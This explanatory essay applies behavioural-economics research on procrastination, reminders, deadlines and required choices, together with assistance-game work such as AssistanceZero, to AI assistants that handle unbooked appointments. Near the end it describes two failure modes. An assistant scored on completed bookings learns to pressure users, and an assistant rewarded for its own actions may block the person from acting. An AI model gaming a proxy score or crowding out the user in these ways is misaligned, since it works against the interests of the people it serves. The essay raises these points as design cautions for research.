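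As the deadline approaches, asking becomes worthwhile at a lower p, because the procrastinator has more to lose. The assistant must also decide what to do if no reply arrives in time. In the example with a 50 percent chance of a reply, it should then book if p is above 0.5, and otherwise leave the appointment unbooked. When the deadline is far away, waiting to ask may be better. If there is a 30 percent chance that the user will settle the matter tomorrow without help, waiting a day avoids an average loss of 0.3 from asking, so asking today is better only if the delay would cause a larger loss.

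In this example, wrong answers matter more than the burden of asking. A wrong answer may also be sincere, since a naive procrastinator expects to book tomorrow. Ericson (2014), in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, cites a study in which people expected to claim rebates about 80 percent of the time but did so about 30 percent of the time. "Shall I book it now?" is therefore probably a better question than "Are you going to book it?", because a yes lets the assistant act at once without relying on the person's forecast.

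### How much a reminder achieves

*Nudges at the Dentist* (Altmann and Traxler, 2014) reports a field experiment with a dentist in Bonn. The researchers randomly assigned patients who were due for a check-up to receive no reminder, a neutral postcard or one of four postcards about the benefits of prevention. The data cover 1,227 due check-ups.

Within a month, 19.3 percent of reminded patients had arranged an appointment, compared with 8.9 percent of the others. More than half of the reminded group's bookings would not have happened that month without a postcard. After 100 days, the figures were 33.8 and 26.0 percent, so the reminders partly brought forward bookings that patients would have made later. If every extra booking is worth 10, as in the appointment example, the first month's effect is worth about 1 unit per patient, and a reminder would be worth sending unless it caused more annoyance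 than that.

The neutral postcard had the highest response rate, 23.0 percent, but its advantage over the others was not statistically significant. If patients had stayed away because they underestimated the benefits, the postcards explaining those benefits should have worked better than the neutral one. Altmann and Traxler conclude that the reminders worked mainly by overcoming limited memory and attention. The postcards also gave the dentist's phone number, which could have made booking easier, but Altmann and Traxler cite a British trial in which adding contact details to a reminder made no difference.

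None of the postcards had a significant effect on privately insured patients. Altmann and Traxler suggest that these patients may plan check-ups more deliberately because they typically pay more for them. This fits the idea that people who wait on purpose can ignore a reminder, but the experiment did not measure patients' reasons. Two-thirds of reminded patients had still not booked after 100 days, and some of them must have had other obstacles.

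*Forgetting and Heterogeneity in Task Delay*, by Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, uses records of 6.6 million New York parking tickets issued to 2 million people over two years. A policy change and a field experiment varied the letters people received. The letters acted mostly as reminders, and their content mattered little. The tickets led to $424 million in fines and another $85 million in late penalties, according to Smith School of Business' *When a Nudge Can Hurt the Disadvantaged*.

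The later version, *Reminders Work, but for Whom?* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2022), confirms that people responded strongly to reminders on average, but finds the effect weakest among those who rarely responded to tickets. These people paid substantial late penalties and came disproportionately from disadvantaged groups. They also reacted strongly to incentives, so ignoring a letter is poor evidence that someone is content to pay the penalty. If an assistant learned from the average response, it would overestimate how well reminders work for the people who most need help. After one or two unanswered reminders, an assistant should try something else, such as asking what the obstacle is.

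### When people expect the reminder

Ericson's model of forgetting and present bias shows how a promised reminder can do harm. Suppose a check-up brings benefits worth 10 later, booking it takes effort worth 6 on the day, and the person is naive with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 1. Booking today feels worth 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2. If the promised reminder makes them sure they will remember tomorrow, booking then feels worth 0.8 × (10 − 6) = 3.2, so they wait, and they make the same choice every day. If they think they have only a 50 percent chance of remembering, waiting feels worth 1.6, so they book today.

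Promising this present-biased person a daily reminder removes their reason to act at once, and without a deadline they will never book. An unexpected reminder cannot cause this delay, because it does not change their plans until it arrives. But a person without present bias benefits from knowing that a reminder will come, since they can safely wait for a convenient day. Whether the assistant should announce a reminder in advance therefore depends on whether present bias is causing the inaction, which is still uncertain.

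Ericson shows that naive people may also put off setting their own reminders. Suppose a reminder is worth 1 unit to someone and takes 0.9 units of effort to set up. With a β of 0.8, the benefit feels worth only 0.8 today, so they keep planning to set it up tomorrow, as the household does with its tariff form. An assistant can avoid this delay by setting the reminder for them.

The timing of a reminder also matters. An early reminder gives a procrastinator time to put the task off and forget it again, so the best date can be much later than for an unbiased person. But if the reminder arrives too late, the person may not get a convenient day before the deadline.

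Ericson (2017) shows that assuming perfect memory biases estimates of present bias, because far fewer people complete a task at the deadline if some have forgotten it. An assistant that adjusts its help to a user's estimated present bias (β) should therefore estimate their memory at the same time.

### Deadlines that work and deadlines that don't

A deadline gives people a reason to act before they forget. *Deadlines and Cognitive Limitations* (Altmann, Traxler and Weinschenk, 2017) tested this at a dental clinic over more than three years, with about 3,600 observations. To earn a reward, one group of patients had to arrange a check-up within one week and another within three weeks. A third group had no deadline.

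After three weeks, patients in both groups with deadlines were significantly more likely to have booked than those in the group without one. The share who had booked was still around 10 percent higher after 100 days, long after the deadlines had passed. In a smaller follow-up, more patients booked within a three-week deadline than a six-week one, although the difference was not statistically significant. Someone with a perfect memory should be at least as likely to finish when they have more time.

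The timing of bookings also suggests forgetting. Among patients who had not yet booked, the booking rate fell steadily or fell and then rose. With perfect memory, it should have risen towards the deadline. A mixture of prompt and slow patients could produce a similar pattern, so Altmann and colleagues grouped patients by how quickly they were likely to respond. The patterns were broadly similar across groups, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

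Deadlines had the largest effect on groups that seldom booked without one, but the parking letters had the least effect on people who seldom responded. The tasks and people differed too much to compare these results directly, but a deadline with a reward changes someone's incentives, which a letter mostly does not do. An assistant should not assume that someone who ignores reminders will also ignore deadlines.

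Evidence for deadlines on longer work is much weaker. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported two field studies and a laboratory study in which people set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them. They concluded that people recognise their tendency to procrastinate, but that self-set deadlines improve performance less than some imposed ones. In the second study, evenly spaced deadlines imposed by the experimenters were especially effective.

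*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* repeated that study with adults enrolled at a large American public university. Changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance and on several survey measures. Evenly spaced deadlines had no particular advantage. These results agree with Bisin and Hyndman's experiment on self-imposed deadlines.

An assistant can still offer a commitment, but it should not impose one on everyone who is late or expect one to get long work finished. The dental results support short deadlines for a single small step, such as making a phone call.

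### Requiring an answer

An assistant could also make the person choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examines a large American financial firm that did this unintentionally. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The firm then switched to a telephone system, and employees joined only if they called.

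The researchers compared people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with people hired in the same months of 1998. Requiring an answer raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. Three months after joining, employees who had to answer were saving at rates the others would take about 30 months to reach. Most of the inactivity under the telephone system looks like delay, since people would eventually have made similar choices.

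The firm did not formally penalize employees for ignoring the form, yet only about 5 percent failed to return it. It arrived with other forms that the law required, and the personnel department followed up with anyone who didn't return it. We cannot separate the effect of requiring an answer from the effect of replacing paper with a phone number using this comparison. Other changes to the plan probably made joining more attractive in 1998, so the effect may be larger than 28 points.

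Carroll and colleagues also model when each policy is best. Requiring a choice works well when people procrastinate a lot and want very different things from one another. A default works better when most people want the same thing, or when they know too little to choose well. Someone torn between two treatments is neither procrastinating nor poorly informed, and forcing them to choose may only produce a decision they later reverse.

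For the appointment, an assistant could require a reply but accept "not yet" with a date. A user who is waiting on purpose can then keep waiting with little effort. The assistant also learns that the user has considered the matter, which makes continued inaction until that date much easier to interpret.

### Computing the policy as a game

The appointment example has one decision and two possible causes. With many tasks, an assistant must plan a series of actions, questions and pauses, each of which changes what the user does next. It can calculate this plan by modeling the problem as an assistance game, in which asking a question has value whenever the answer would improve later actions.

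In *AssistanceZero*, a person and an assistant build a house in Minecraft, and only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct block adds 1 to their shared reward and each wrong one subtracts 1. Either player can also do nothing for a step.

A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to avoid building before it had learned to predict what the person wanted. AssistanceZero separates predicting what the person wants from choosing how to help. One part of its neural network predicts the person's goal and another predicts their next action. The algorithm then searches through possible futures to choose the assistant's action.

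With the human model the researchers preferred, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26 percent of each house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated people, and acted only when it was confident what they would do next, reduced them to 240. Sixteen real participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero's help. They rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by copying the expert.

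The choice of human model made a large difference. Two of the models, one of which approximated the softmax rule, assumed that people pursue their goal almost optimally. These models completed about 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while real people completed 42 percent. Assistants trained with these models performed worst across the range of simulated partners. An assistant that expects people to work that fast can mistake an ordinary pause for a sign that the person does not want the next block.

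The preferred model combined planning with imitation of five people and completed 44 percent in five minutes. Models with a memory of earlier steps predicted real players better than models without one. Memory would probably also help a model predict someone who has postponed a form nine times.

Even this model leaves out much of what matters for inaction. It plans as though its partner will do nothing, so it never plans to wait while the assistant finishes a wall. The imitation part may have learned some of this waiting behavior, because half of the recorded sessions included a human helper. A player building a house with the blueprint in view also has little chance to forget the goal or postpone it. To handle an unbooked appointment, the human model would need to include attention, present bias and reliance on the assistant.

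*AssistanceZero* shows that a large assistance game can produce a useful assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that earlier algorithms, including AssistanceZero, work well in practice but are not guaranteed to be optimal. Computing the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. The 2026 paper's methods for communication games, a subclass of assistance games, rely on one player's learning being more stable than the other's. Similarly, it might help for a practical assistant to change its habits slowly, so that users can learn what will happen if they do nothing.

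### When the assistant changes the evidence

Suppose an assistant starts automatically booking check-ups for a user who used to book most of their own. A year later, the user has made no bookings and cancelled none of the assistant's. A learner may infer from the missing bookings that the user has lost interest in check-ups, or become ever more certain from the missing cancellations that the user approves of the assistant's bookings. Neither inference is sound, because a user who relies on the assistant would do nothing whether or not each booking suited them.

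To learn more, the assistant has to see what the user does when no check-up has been booked for them. It could hold back on one booking in 20, at times when a delay is harmless. If a wanted booking is worth 10, the average loss is at most 0.5 per check-up. The assistant must also tell the user when it has not booked, since otherwise the user may do nothing only because they think it has.

Altmann and Traxler's experiment offers some evidence on whether people come to depend on help. Among patients who were due for a check-up twice, those reminded only the first time were 2.7 percentage points more likely to book the second time than those never reminded. That is reassuring, but this part of the study covered only 392 patients, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of about 8 points to a rise of about 13. Patients who receive a postcard also still have to make the call, whereas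 someone whose assistant makes every booking has less reason to keep track of when the next check-up is due.

The way developers score an assistant can make the problem worse. Suppose half of users with an unbooked appointment are procrastinating and half are waiting on purpose. Repeated pressure raises the chance of booking by 40 percentage points among procrastinators and by 30 among deliberate waiters. Completed bookings rise by 35 points overall, so an assistant scored on them would learn to pressure users. With the values from the appointment example, though, procrastinators' gains add 2 units to the average across all users and deliberate waiters' losses subtract 3, so the pressure leaves users 1 unit worse off on average.

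*AssistanceZero* gives a related warning about rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which the researchers tried in order to make the standard method more active. This could be dangerous because an assistant might then prevent the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. A shared reward removes that incentive if it measures what the person wants.

The same work suggests training chatbots in assistance games, where a second language model judges at the end of each conversation whether the simulated user's task is complete. This would give the chatbot a reason to ask clarifying questions. But if every simulated user wants their task completed, the chatbot will never learn to leave a task undone. The training set would also need users who are right to wait, and the judge would have to give the chatbot a full score for leaving their appointments unbooked.
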